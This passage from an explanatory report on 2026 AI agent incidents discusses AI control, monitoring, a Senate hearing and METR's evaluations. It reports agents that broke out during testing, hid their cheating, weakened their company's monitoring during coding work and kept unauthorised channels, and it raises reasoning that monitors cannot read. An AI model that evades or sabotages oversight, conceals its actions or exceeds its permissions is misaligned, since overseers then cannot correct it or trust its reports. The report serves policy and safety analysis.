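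This reading explains how the agents got so far, but not why hundreds of them tried to. It is also least helpful for the agents METR studied in the spring. A company can seal off a hacking test, but not an agent that repairs its software, because that agent needs access to the software, and often to the internet, to be useful. For those agents, a company has to rely on permissions, monitoring and the agents' restraint.

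### Whether control can keep up

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, take a position between these two. They agree that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but think controlling agents will take more than thirty-year-old security practice, because controls will have to improve as agents do. They want more research on control, usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They expect an extra dollar spent on this work to do more good than one spent on making the models better behaved.

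They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to what could go wrong before release. METR had been making the second point since 2025. But they think the incidents support their view that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents in the July incidents were poor at hiding, did limited damage and provoked a fierce public reaction.

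Events after July give this view some support. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, kept its largest planned run on hold and began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for evaluations like the one that went wrong. When a model in training reached the internet in September, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI had taken 11 days in July. The improvement came from the kind of investment Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

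Other evidence counts against them. Two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary coding work in the autumn, after it had tightened its controls. The faster detection also relies heavily on reading what agents write, which became less informative with Astra. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied, because researchers had already seen reasoning of that kind in an OpenAI model the year before. He knew of no reliable technical solution.

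A model that hid its actions from people might also give no early warning of danger. The July agents' actions were easy to reconstruct because the agents were not hiding from people, and even then outsiders had to discover the German website. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the next few months, when money and attention can still close obvious gaps. Their optimism is harder to extend to models that can misbehave without writing anything down.

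### The Senate hearing and the second assessment

Painter told the same hearing that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do. Krishnan reports that Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and which incidents have occurred.

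This was a modest request, but events that autumn had shown why METR needed it. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents might never become public. Even in Europe, where the law is stricter, the reporting rules may not cover the research model that did most of the work in the July breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If companies disclose only the rogue deployments that affect other organizations' systems, an evaluator cannot tell whether rogue deployments are becoming more robust.

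The hearing's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to pay for the damage their agents cause. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour liability, which would give companies a reason to invest in control before an incident. Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. The senators did not agree on what to do next.

METR had tentatively planned a second round of its cross-industry study for late 2026. As of 5 December, it did not appear to have published one or announced that work had begun. Its work since the summer has mostly dealt with one company, one incident or one kind of evidence at a time, so nobody has repeated the comparison that would show how far robustness has risen since March.

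A second study could include a test based on the problems OpenAI had during one week in July. Staff would put a group of agents with an unauthorised channel into a copy of the company's systems, then remove the group as they normally would. They would then start a new group of agents and check whether it rebuilt the channel or found anything useful the first group had left behind.
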